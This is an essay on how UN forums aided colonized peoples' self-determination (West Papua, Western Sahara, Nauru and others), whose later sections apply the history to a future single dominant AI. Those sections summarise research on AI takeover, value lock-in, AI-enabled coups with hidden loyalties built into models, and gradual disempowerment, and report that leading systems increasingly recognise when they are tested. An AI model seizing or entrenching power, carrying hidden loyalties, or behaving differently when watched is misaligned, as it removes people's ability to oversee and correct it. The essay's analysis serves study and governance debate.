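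Michael Scott, an Anglican priest, worked for both the Namibians and the Nagas. In the late 1940s he took the petitions of the Herero people of South West Africa to the UN, where he got a hearing for their claim against South Africa with the help of India, his best ally there. But the Nagas wanted to leave India. In 1960 Scott helped their leader, Angami Zapu Phizo, reach London to publicize their case. He later joined a peace mission to Nagaland, and India expelled him in 1966.

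Walker's argument is a serious problem for any account in which self-determination simply spread. The governments that did most to establish the norm also decided where it would not apply, and some of them had a direct interest in that decision. Her cases do not show that the norm had no effect, though. South West Africa, like Nagaland, bordered the country that ruled it, but its status as a former League mandate gave Scott and the Herero a recognized claim that the Nagas lacked. South West Africa eventually became an independent state, while Nagaland is still part of India.

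### West Papua's vote of 1969

West Papua, the western half of New Guinea, clearly met the salt-water test while the Dutch governed it. They had kept it when they gave up the rest of the Indies in 1949, and by 1961 they were preparing it for independence. Indonesia claimed it as part of the former Dutch colony and threatened war. In 1962 the Kennedy administration brokered an agreement that handed the territory to Indonesia after a brief UN administration and promised the inhabitants an "act of free choice" by the end of 1969.

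The agreement said that all adults could take part in accordance with international practice. Instead, Indonesia selected just over a thousand representatives from a population of about 800,000, and they declared unanimously for Indonesia in front of officials and soldiers. The American ambassador, Marshall Green, described the inhabitants as "stone age, illiterate tribal groups", among whom free elections would be a farce. The 1960 Declaration had ruled out this argument, and if Green was right about the Papuans, their territory also failed Resolution 1541's test for merging with another state. The Assembly took note of the result with no votes against. It rejected Ghana's proposal for a further vote in the territory by 1975.

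A comparison with East Timor suggests that UN status still had some value. Indonesia invaded the Portuguese colony in December 1975, days after the territory declared independence, and annexed it the following year. Officials in Australia, New Zealand and the United States privately doubted that East Timor could be a viable state. The United States soon began voting against resolutions that supported East Timor, and it tried but failed to get the territory off the Decolonization Committee's agenda. The UN never recognized the annexation.

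When Indonesia's dictatorship collapsed in 1998, East Timor and West Papua both had independence movements. The new president offered East Timor a UN-run vote in 1999, in which 78 per cent of voters chose independence, but he offered West Papua no vote. East Timor's place on the UN list of non-self-governing territories gave Portugal and others a legal basis for demanding one. Unlike East Timor, West Papua also has one of the world's largest gold and copper mines, and Indonesian nationalists had claimed it since 1945.

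### Western Sahara from 1975 to 2026

Western Sahara was a fairly simple test of the norm when Spain withdrew, because it was on the UN's list of non-self-governing territories and the World Court had just said that its people should decide its future. In October 1975 the Tunisian president, Habib Bourguiba, asked a French newspaper, "Self-determination for 40,000 nomads?" and called the territory "a little phantom state". A Spanish census had counted about 74,000 people the year before. Morocco sent several hundred thousand civilians to the border, and Spain agreed to hand the territory to Morocco and Mauritania. The Polisario Front, an independence movement backed by Algeria, fought both countries. Morocco took over Mauritania's share after Mauritania gave it up in 1979.

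In 1988, Morocco and Polisario accepted a plan for a referendum in Western Sahara. The UN mission MINURSO arrived in 1991 and was supposed to organize the vote, which would offer independence or integration with Morocco. It never took place because the parties could not agree on who was eligible to vote (Lederer 2026, *Rival US and Russia resolutions on disputed Western Sahara are defeated*). In 2007, Morocco instead proposed autonomy for the territory under Moroccan sovereignty. The United States recognized Moroccan sovereignty in December 2020, when Morocco agreed to restore relations with Israel.

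On 31 October 2025 the Security Council adopted Resolution 2797, which called for talks on Western Sahara "taking as basis Morocco's Autonomy Proposal" and recognized that genuine autonomy "could represent a most feasible outcome". The resolution also asked for a solution that "provides for the self-determination of the people of Western Sahara". The vote was 11 to none, with China, Pakistan and Russia abstaining and Algeria not taking part, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Adopts Resolution 2797 (2025)* (2025). Algeria's delegate quoted Woodrow Wilson on peoples being handed from one sovereignty to another, and complained that the text neglected the Sahrawis' aspirations. Denmark voted for the resolution but said its vote did not amount to recognition of Moroccan sovereignty.

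The next American draft went further, calling autonomy under Morocco "the only feasible solution" and proposing to close MINURSO in April 2027 and replace it with a political mission that would not prepare a referendum. It received 11 votes on 30 October 2026, but Russia vetoed it. A Russian draft that would only have extended the mission for a year then received three votes in favour, one against and 11 abstentions, according to Xinhua's *Security Council fails to renew mandate of UN mission for Western Sahara* (2026). The mandate expired the following night. Morocco welcomed this and Polisario expressed concern, according to Reuters' *UN peacekeeping mission in Western Sahara ends after 35 years* (2026).

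The Secretary-General, António Guterres, said that the mission's departure "does not abrogate" the Sahrawis' right to self-determination, and his envoy will keep seeking a settlement (allAfrica, *UN 'Stands Ready' to Keep Supporting Peace Efforts As Minurso Mission Ends*, 2026). The American delegate also said that his draft supported the principle. Washington has long supported self-determination without equating it with independence, which William Rogers, Nixon's secretary of state, described as "only one of several possible outcomes." The UN's rules also allow other outcomes, but they require the people to choose, and eleven members of the Council were willing to name the outcome before anyone had asked the Sahrawis.

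### Nauru, Seychelles and Tuvalu

Western Sahara's small population counted against it in 1975, but far smaller territories were becoming independent at the time. Nauru, a Pacific trust territory under Australian administration, had only about 3,000 indigenous inhabitants when it became a state in January 1968. The General Assembly had asked for independence by that month. Nauru also had phosphate, which Australian and New Zealand farmers bought below the world price.

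Australia had a material reason to stay in Nauru, and its officials told the British Colonial Office that control of the phosphate was the only obstacle to independence. They planned a package deal in which the Nauruans would get "independence" in return for a guaranteed supply at fixed prices. The Nauruans did better than that, buying out the mining operation within a few years. Their leader, Hammer DeRoburt, pressed their demands stubbornly, but he had no army, no superpower behind him and no way to hurt Australia with a strike. UN supervision and the knowledge that refusal would look bad were among his few advantages, which makes Nauru perhaps the best single case for a normative explanation.

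In Seychelles the largest party, led by James Mancham, wanted closer ties with Britain and won elections in 1970 and 1974. Britain was not interested in integrating the islands, and African governments supported the rival party, which wanted independence. Mancham switched to supporting independence in 1974, and Seychelles became independent in 1976. The people of the Ellice Islands, now Tuvalu, mainly wanted to separate from the Gilbert Islands, which Britain governed as part of the same colony. They voted for separation by more than ten to one in 1974, with UN observers present, and Tuvalu became independent in 1978 with fewer than 8,000 people. The rule against changing colonial borders was evidently easy to set aside when both the colonial ruler and the neighbours were willing.

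Britain wanted to stop paying for its remote islands, and in 1968 it had announced that it was withdrawing most of its forces from east of Suez. The expense explains why Britain wanted to leave, but not why the islands became independent states. Earlier governments had traded unwanted islands. Britain ceded Heligoland to Germany in 1890, and Denmark sold its Caribbean islands to the United States in 1917. In the 1950s British officials regarded many small colonies as unfit ever to be independent. By the 1970s a government could no longer sell an island along with its people, and colonies no longer had to be judged ready for independence.

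British records give some direct evidence of the change. Around 1970 officials concluded that denying a right to self-determination was hurting Britain in other human rights arguments, and one wrote that Britain had "more to gain than lose" by conceding some form of the right. They also expected small territories to keep close ties with London after independence. *Self-Determination, Human Rights, and the End of Empire in the 1970s* says pressure in UN committees led Britain, the United States, France and Australia to hold consultations and referendums in their territories, and cites Grenada's independence in 1974 as one result. When Grenada became independent, much of the opposition was on strike against the prime minister because it feared what he would do without British supervision.

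| Territory | Local mobilization | Cost to the ruler of staying | UN pressure | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Angola, Mozambique, Guinea-Bissau | Guerrilla wars | Very high | Strong, for independence | Independent 1974–75, after a coup in Lisbon |
| Rhodesia | Guerrilla war | High by 1979 | Strong, for majority rule, with sanctions | Independent 1980 |
| Namibia | Guerrilla war | High by 1988 | Strong, for independence | Independent 1990 |
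| Katanga | Divided | High for the Congo | Strong, against secession | Back in the Congo, 1963 |
| Biafra | Very strong among the Igbo | Very high | None for independence | Back in Nigeria, 1970 |
| West Papua | Scattered armed resistance | Low | Weak after 1962 | Under Indonesia since 1963 |
| Western Sahara | Strong | High | For a referendum, weakening from 2025 | Mostly under Morocco |
| Nauru | Small and peaceful | Low, with a profit from phosphate | Strong, with a deadline | Independent 1968 |
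| Seychelles | Divided | Low, but some subsidy | Moderate | Independent 1976 |
| Tuvalu | Mainly for leaving the Gilberts | Low, but some subsidy | Moderate | Independent 1978 |

Mobilization predicts the outcomes poorly, since Biafra had far more of it than Tuvalu, but only Tuvalu secured independence. UN support predicts them somewhat better, but it came late or had little effect where a neighbour wanted the territory and the departing ruler would not defend it. Guatemala claimed Belize too, but most UN members supported Belize's independence, and British troops stayed to protect it after it became independent in 1981.

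### How far great powers made the new states

The mobilization column is consistent with Tesser's argument in *Rethinking the End of Empire*, which covers waves of new states between 1770 and 1970. She argues that scholars have greatly exaggerated how many people in the empires were nationalists who wanted a separate state. Unrest was often about wages, land, religion or local power. Officials in distant capitals tended to see it as nationalist, and their standard response was to recognize a new autonomous region or state. Great powers also helped turn demands for equality or autonomy into demands for independence, sometimes by accident and sometimes to weaken a rival. In Africa and Asia, she writes, activists pursued several possible futures after 1945, in some cases well into the 1950s.

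Several of these cases support her. American diplomacy decided West Papua's future in 1962, and American and French support has strengthened Morocco's hold on Western Sahara. Seychelles and Tuvalu became states without a mass independence movement, and Britain's preferences mattered more there than popular pressure did.

Her account works less well in southern Africa. The United States was content with Portuguese rule in the early 1970s, but guerrillas with Soviet, Chinese and Cuban help made it unsustainable. The guerrillas did the fighting and Portuguese officers overthrew the dictatorship, although the foreign help could also be called great-power politics. The great powers also did not impose the rule that stopped Biafra's secession, since they were divided over Biafra while most African governments agreed.

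Part of Tesser's argument follows from her definition of statehood as the result of recognition by the great powers, which means no state can exist without them. Guinea-Bissau is hard to reconcile with that definition, because dozens of governments recognized it in 1973 while the United States, Britain and France still did not. Great powers could usually block or rescue a particular claim, but they did not choose which claims the General Assembly would regard as legitimate, as Portugal's difficulties there suggest.

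## What could replace an international forum under a single dominant AI

The great powers of the 1960s and 1970s could not choose which claims the General Assembly treated as legitimate, because none of them could silence or ignore all the others. Some researchers think advanced AI could produce an actor able to silence or ignore everyone else. A single dominant AI is an AI system, acting on its own or controlled by one state or company, that no other actor or coalition can check. People who objected to its rule would have no forum like the General Assembly of 1960 to appeal to.

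No AI has ever ruled a population, so we can only reason by analogy about what might replace the General Assembly under one. We can't learn from the history of decolonization how such an AI would behave, but we can use it to identify features of the international system that may have helped colonized peoples, then ask which of them would be missing. Even that list is uncertain, because the UN's effect on the end of empire is hard to separate from the effects of war, money and American power.

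### What the UN supplied

| What colonized peoples had | How it helped them | If nobody could check the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Votes for weak states | A poor country's vote counted as much as Britain's | Governments could still vote, but the dominant party could ignore the result |
| A growing majority | Each independence added a member to the Assembly | The dominant party would decide whether anyone became independent |
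| Hearings and publicity | Petitioners could embarrass a government in front of others | Hearings could continue, if the dominant party allowed people to report them |
| Rival great powers | Washington and Moscow both wanted the new states as allies | Gone, by definition |
| Rulers who cared about their standing | Governments avoided open defence of colonialism | Depends on the values of the AI or its controller |

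A dominant AI might well let diplomats keep meeting, if only to provide the "safety valve" that Welles had recommended to Roosevelt in 1941. The General Assembly became more than a safety valve partly because the United States soon had a rival and disagreed with Britain about colonies. When the Dutch defied the Security Council over Indonesia, they relented largely because they risked losing American military aid. Without an outside power that can withhold something of value, a vote mostly just records opinion.

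Standing would be harder to replace. Governments in a norm cascade conform largely to belong and to be well thought of, but a ruler without peers has no group to belong to and needs nobody's good opinion to get loans or allies. A human controller might still want admiration, and a developer might have trained an AI to care what people think of it, but no outside pressure would sustain either concern. There would also be no tipping point, because only one actor's agreement would matter. Of the three stages in the life cycle of a norm, only the first, persuasion, would still work as described.

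### Bostrom's singleton

The usual term for the general idea is "singleton", which the philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines it as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. It can prevent any threat to its own supremacy, from inside or outside, and effectively control the major features of its domain, such as taxes and the allocation of territory.

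The definition covers a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship and a superintelligent machine that nobody can thwart. This makes it broader than a single dominant AI, since the citizens of a world republic could vote their government out. A singleton need not run everything. Bostrom imagines a machine that enforces a few background conditions, such as security, and is otherwise almost undetectable in daily life.

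Bostrom argues that a singleton could be good or bad, depending on its kind. Any singleton can solve coordination problems that independent powers may be unable to solve. A good one could end arms races, prevent a wasteful scramble for resources in space, and stop one group from using a technological lead to take everything. The last benefit depends on timing, because the group with the lead might become the singleton. Bostrom suggests that a singleton created beforehand could share the gains more fairly.

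The danger is that "if a singleton goes bad, a whole civilization goes bad". When one state among many governs badly, others may overtake it, invade it, take in its emigrants or give its reformers an example to copy. A bad singleton, such as a dominant AI, would face none of these pressures. Most of them worked against empires: Ghana was an example to Nigeria, independent Mozambique sheltered Rhodesia's guerrillas, and Algerian nationalists worked from Tunis and New York.

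One of Bostrom's examples closely resembles a norm cascade. A moral code might require its followers to favour one another, and once enough actors had joined, it would be in everyone else's interest to join too. If the code was detailed enough to coordinate the whole world's behaviour, it would itself be a singleton, so a world could have many governments and still have a single highest authority. The norm against colonialism never came close to this. Its followers disagreed about what it required, and Portugal kept its airbase lease with the United States and its seat in NATO while violating it.

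### How power could become permanent

Colonial rule had always been vulnerable to time, because ministers died, armies tired and ideas changed. *AGI and Lock-in*, a 2022 report by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all the intellectual work people do, could remove most of these sources of change. Their argument has three steps:

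1. Digital information can last almost indefinitely if many copies exist and a system regularly compares them and corrects errors. An institution could preserve a detailed record of its goals in this way, along with AI systems that understand them. If a new question arose centuries later, it could consult an unaltered copy of the original.
2. AI systems with those goals could fill every post in the institution. It would not have to recruit successors who might think differently, and its members could check one another for drift.
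3. If the institution also held overwhelming economic and military power, no rebel or rival could overthrow it, and it could spread its copies widely enough to survive natural disasters.

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman conclude that such an institution could probably pursue almost any set of values for millions of years, and plausibly trillions. They claim only that this would be technically feasible, not that anyone will do it, and they assume that developers will have learned to give AI systems goals reliably. A broad coalition could use the same methods as a dictator, for example to preserve elections or minority rights.

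A small group would first have to gain that much power. *AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) notes that people who seize power have needed many others to cooperate, including soldiers and officials, any of whom might refuse. AI could replace those people, which would let a small group seize power without them. The paper identifies three main dangers: leaders could staff an army or a government with AI systems loyal only to them, someone could build a hidden loyalty into systems that others then deploy, and a few people at a company or in a government could have sole access to the most powerful capabilities.

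In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe a scenario in which people lose influence over their states without anyone having to plan a coup. They argue that states serve their inhabitants partly because of elections, but also because they need people's labour, taxes and military service. They compare a state that no longer needs these to an oil-rich "rentier" state, which can live off its exports and pay less attention to its citizens. Competition pushes each government and company to replace people with cheaper and better AI, even if everyone would prefer a world in which nobody did.

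Kulveit and colleagues think the usual answer, that democratic institutions would correct the problem, may only move it elsewhere. Suppose a government taxes AI companies and pays every citizen an income. Citizens then depend on the state for their living, while the state no longer depends on them for its revenue. They may keep voting, but with less and less influence over the government. This argument is about incentives and could be too pessimistic about countries with strong courts and habits of self-government. Norway had both before it found oil, and it remained a democracy.

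*Why do we need social singularity?* (August 2026) critiques this scenario and a similar one by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh. It points out that such accounts assume technical progress continues without interruption while people gradually lose power. That assumption is questionable because building AI takes chip factories, power stations and stable governments. People who are losing their livelihoods can disrupt all of these while they still have influence. But disruption can also help whoever promises order, so it would not necessarily return power to the public.

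### Keeping several powers in being

The most direct way to preserve what the UN offered is to prevent any one actor from becoming dominant. *AI-enabled coups* proposes giving several parties access to the strongest systems, auditing those systems for hidden loyalties, and ensuring that no single official can command an AI military force. Internationally, preventing dominance requires at least two powers that can each refuse the other's demands.

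Decolonization supports this proposal more than the others. Neither superpower was especially principled, but their rivalry still gave weak states bargaining power. Hatta's republic gained American support largely because Washington wanted a barrier to communism. An arrangement that works among selfish governments does not depend on first working out how to give an AI good values.

But competition also drives the process that Kulveit and colleagues fear. A government that keeps people in its army and administration may fall behind one that replaces them with AI, so in a world of several AI powers, every population could lose influence at once. Competition also risks the arms races that Bostrom describes. And rivals sometimes settle their differences by sacrificing a third party's interests, as happened to the Papuans in 1962. With several powers, outside help would remain possible but not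 guaranteed.

This remedy also can't replace a forum under an AI that is already dominant, because it works only by preventing that dominance.

### Rules and review bodies fixed in advance

Before anyone becomes dominant, the strongest actors might agree on rules that would bind whichever of them did, and on a body to review its behavior. They would have a reason to agree while none of them knew who would win. The technology that Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman describe could then make the rules far harder to break than a treaty, because AI systems that controlled weapons or essential services could refuse any order that violated the rules.

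Old commitments did help some colonized peoples. South Africa accepted its mandate over South West Africa in 1920, when it expected to keep the territory more or less permanently. Half a century later, the World Court relied on that mandate in ruling that South Africa had to leave. The Nagas had no similar case because nobody had made them such a promise.

But the Court could do this only because it read the mandate's "sacred trust" as a term whose meaning changes. If the governments of 1945 had been able to fix the UN Charter's meaning permanently, most colonies would have had a right to "self-government" but not to independence, because the colonial powers would accept no more than that. People in the colonies had almost no part in writing the Charter. If AI companies and great powers met today, they would likewise leave out most of the people affected, and they could easily write their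 own mistakes into precise rules.

The drafters could include a procedure for amendment, but whoever controlled it would have much of the power that the rules were supposed to limit. A review body could also be ignored. Britain still holds the Chagos Islands seven years after the World Court told it to leave, even though Britain has allies, courts and a reputation to worry about. A reviewer of a dominant AI would need a practical means of stopping it, such as control over its hardware, and the AI would have to be unable or unwilling to take that control away.

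### Deliberation hosted by the AI

A dominant AI could run the forum itself. It could ask people what they wanted, help them argue with one another, and commit to acting on the result. Kulveit and colleagues suggest one component of this, AI delegates that would represent individuals faithfully and keep up with AI decision-making. But they intend the delegates to preserve human influence, not to replace it under a single ruler.

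Such a forum could be much better than the UN at listening. In 1959 the Trusteeship Council dealt with eighty-seven petitions in ten pages. An AI could read every petition in full, in the petitioner's own language, and answer the same day. It could also hear people who had no government to speak for them at the UN, such as the Nagas. A little evidence suggests that AI can help with the discussion itself. In a 2024 experiment by Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind, people in Britain discussed divisive political questions in small groups. They preferred AI-written statements of the group's common ground to those of human mediators 56 per cent of the time.

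A dominant AI that ran the forum would be hearing complaints against itself. It would choose the agenda, summarize the evidence and count the votes, and it might be persuasive enough to change what people wanted before it asked them. France can decide whether a UN mission visits New Caledonia, but it cannot stop Fiji from complaining about that decision in New York. Under a single AI, participants would have no other place to speak, so they could not tell a fair process from a skilful imitation of one. Even unanimous agreement would not show that a consultation was fair, since Indonesia's "act of free choice" in West Papua also produced it.

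A forum hosted by the AI would be more credible if people could check parts of it without the AI's help, for example by counting ballots by hand or using delegates built by someone else. But to that extent, the AI would no longer be completely dominant.

### Reliance on the AI's own values

If outside checks fail, the remaining check is the AI's own character. Some developers already publish descriptions of the character they want their AI to have. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models says that illegitimate seizures of power have needed "many hands", and it asks Claude to see itself as one of those hands and refuse to help, even if the request comes from Anthropic. Its tests of legitimacy are whether someone is gaining power through a fair process, whether courts, elections or a free press can still hold them to account, and whether they are acting openly. Helping anyone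 seize extreme and illegitimate control over society is one of the few things it forbids absolutely. The 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec ruled out using the company's models to undermine human autonomy or erode participation in civic life.

At best, AI systems that refuse unlawful orders would restore the check that automation removes, because a would-be dictator who commanded them would be no better off than one whose soldiers refuse. These systems would also be able to refuse everywhere at once, while a conscript's refusal removes only one soldier.

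However, a developer or a government with access to a model can remove this check by training a version without these scruples, and Anthropic's constitution covers its general-access models but not every specialized one. The constitution also asks Claude not to deceive its overseers or sabotage their work, so Claude can decline to take part but should not use deception or sabotage to stop them. There is good reason for this restraint, because an AI that overruled people whenever it thought them illegitimate would itself be dangerous.

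Training may also fail to produce the character in the document. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), a new UN body, writes that there are "no scientific guarantees" that AI agents will not violate instructions, and that leading systems are increasingly able to recognize when they are being tested. In a LessWrong forum discussion of *AI-enabled coups*, one commenter argues that a person who used AI to take power would probably make it very easy for a misaligned system to take power for itself, because the plotter would have to trust the AI and could not easily use other people to control it.

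A dominant AI might hold an excellent principle of self-determination and still be wrong about whether it was honouring it. Churchill may well have believed that British policy already met the ideals of the Atlantic Charter, but Attlee, Saw and Azikiwe could publicly interpret the Charter differently. Under a dominant AI, there might be nobody in a position to insist on another interpretation.

None of the four proposals replaces a forum by itself. Having several powers depends least on anyone's good intentions, but it works only while those powers last. Someone has to set up the other three before one actor is dominant, so what people can achieve through existing institutions matters more than the design of institutions for afterwards.

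### What the UN's AI bodies can do now

No actor is currently dominant, although two countries are far ahead. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI reports that the United States has 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's top 500 AI supercomputers and China has 15 per cent. Companies in those two countries develop almost all the leading general-purpose models, while most UN members depend on systems they cannot build, inspect or audit. The Panel warns that this concentration could enable "authoritarian capture".

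The General Assembly established the Panel and an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance in August 2025, both with modest powers. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) gives the Panel 40 experts, who serve in a personal capacity for three years. They review existing research and publish shorter briefs and one annual summary report, which must not prescribe policy. The Dialogue meets for up to two days. The Panel and the Dialogue cannot address military uses of AI, which are the most obvious means of making power uncheckable.

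The terms give neither body the right to inspect a model, demand information from a developer or hear petitions. Even the colonial powers of 1946 had to send the UN statistics about their territories, but this resolution doesn't require AI companies to send it anything comparable.

When the Assembly appointed the Panel's members in early 2026, the United States asked for a recorded vote and lost by 117 to 2, with only Paraguay on its side. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* quotes the American delegate calling the two bodies "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". An Inquirer report quotes the United States as refusing to "cede authority over AI to international bodies" that authoritarian governments might influence. In 1960 Eisenhower wanted to vote for the Declaration and abstained with regret. Isolation in the Assembly evidently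 embarrasses Washington less now than it did then, at least on AI.

The first Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026) counts more than 4,200 participants from nearly 170 states, while all 193 members took part according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*. Delegations agreed on little beyond wanting wider access to the technology. According to EJIL: Talk!, the European Union, Australia and Uruguay wanted AI grounded in human rights law, but the statement of the Group of 77 and China, the main bloc of developing countries, did not mention human rights. In the 1950s, Asian and Arab governments had based their case for self-determination on human rights. Delegations also said very little in their statements about which forum should keep AI from threatening peace.

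UN ODET's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* reproduces the four points of agreement listed in the chairs' summary: AI is promising but has wide effects on society; countries are very unequally equipped for it; human rights, and children in particular, need protection; and "no single government, company or institution can govern AI alone". The last point is true today but would stop being true if one actor became dominant, and the summary includes no plan for that.

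The Dialogue includes all countries on formally equal terms. *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (Center on International Cooperation, 2026) describes this as both the source of the Dialogue's legitimacy and the reason it struggles to agree on more than what every country will accept. Other international discussions are more exclusive. A speaker in a United Nations transcript, citing the Panel's preliminary assessment, said that 118 countries, mostly in the Global South, had no meaningful part in the main ones.

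The next Dialogue will meet in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, chaired by the ambassadors of Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea. The chairs have to consult governments and agree on "common understandings" about priorities, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026). These understandings will inform a review in September 2027, when the Assembly may also reconsider both bodies' terms.

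The duty to report on colonies began just as modestly in 1945, and within a few years a determined majority had turned it into an annual examination. The Panel and the Dialogue could grow in the same way. But that majority knew what it wanted and had fifteen years between the Charter and the Declaration. Governments may not have that long with AI, whose capabilities, according to the Panel, are advancing faster than anyone can measure them.

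### Where the analogy fails

Empires needed the labour and military service of the people they ruled. About two and a half million Indians served in the British Indian Army during the Second World War, and when some 20,000 Indian sailors mutinied in February 1946, British commanders had to wonder how long they could count on other Indian forces. African railway workers in French West Africa struck for five months in 1947 and 1948. An AI with robots and automated factories would not need human workers or soldiers, so strikes and mutinies would lose their force. This is the largest difference between the two cases, and it makes the AI case look worse.

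A ruler that does not need people's labour may still want what they have, even if it might have less reason to rule them. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI systems to compete with humans for land, energy and raw materials. Settler colonies in North America and Australia are a closer comparison than the Gold Coast, since the newcomers wanted land and largely brought their own workforce. The original inhabitants fared terribly, and the salt-water test later excluded them from the right to independence. Kulveit and colleagues compare humanity's possible future to the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America, whose cultures are lively but have little influence over the states around them.

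Colonial rulers also left office. Churchill refused U Saw's request in 1941, lost the 1945 election, and was leading the opposition when Attlee's government gave Burma independence. Turnover did not always help, since Salazar's successor, Marcelo Caetano, continued Portugal's colonial wars for more than five years after taking over in 1968. Still, every succession was a chance for policy to change, and preserved AI systems might never need a successor.

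Home publics and armies could also object. In a January 1961 referendum, about three-quarters of voters approved de Gaulle's policy of self-determination for Algeria. When four retired generals tried to reverse it that April by seizing Algiers, many conscripts refused to follow them, and the revolt collapsed within days. A democratic state that controlled a dominant AI would still have a home public, and a company would have employees, but an AI that answered to nobody would have no home public. Objections would count more if the controller still needed the people making them.

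Finally, a colonial power could leave a colony and survive. Britain could give up Kenya and even hope to keep some influence there. A dominant AI that allowed a truly independent power to develop might lose its dominance everywhere, because that power could build a rival AI. It could more safely offer what London offered its colonies for decades, which was control over their internal affairs under an authority they could not remove. Many people might live comfortably this way, but the drafters of the Atlantic Charter left open whether it would count as self-determination.

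The analogy may also be too pessimistic, because it treats the AI as an empire. European governments took colonies for profit, security and prestige, and had to be argued or forced out of them. An AI need not have any of those motives. If its developers succeeded in giving it a sincere concern for what people want, it might grant self-determination without the decades of struggle that colonized peoples went through, including to groups that the General Assembly never recognized.
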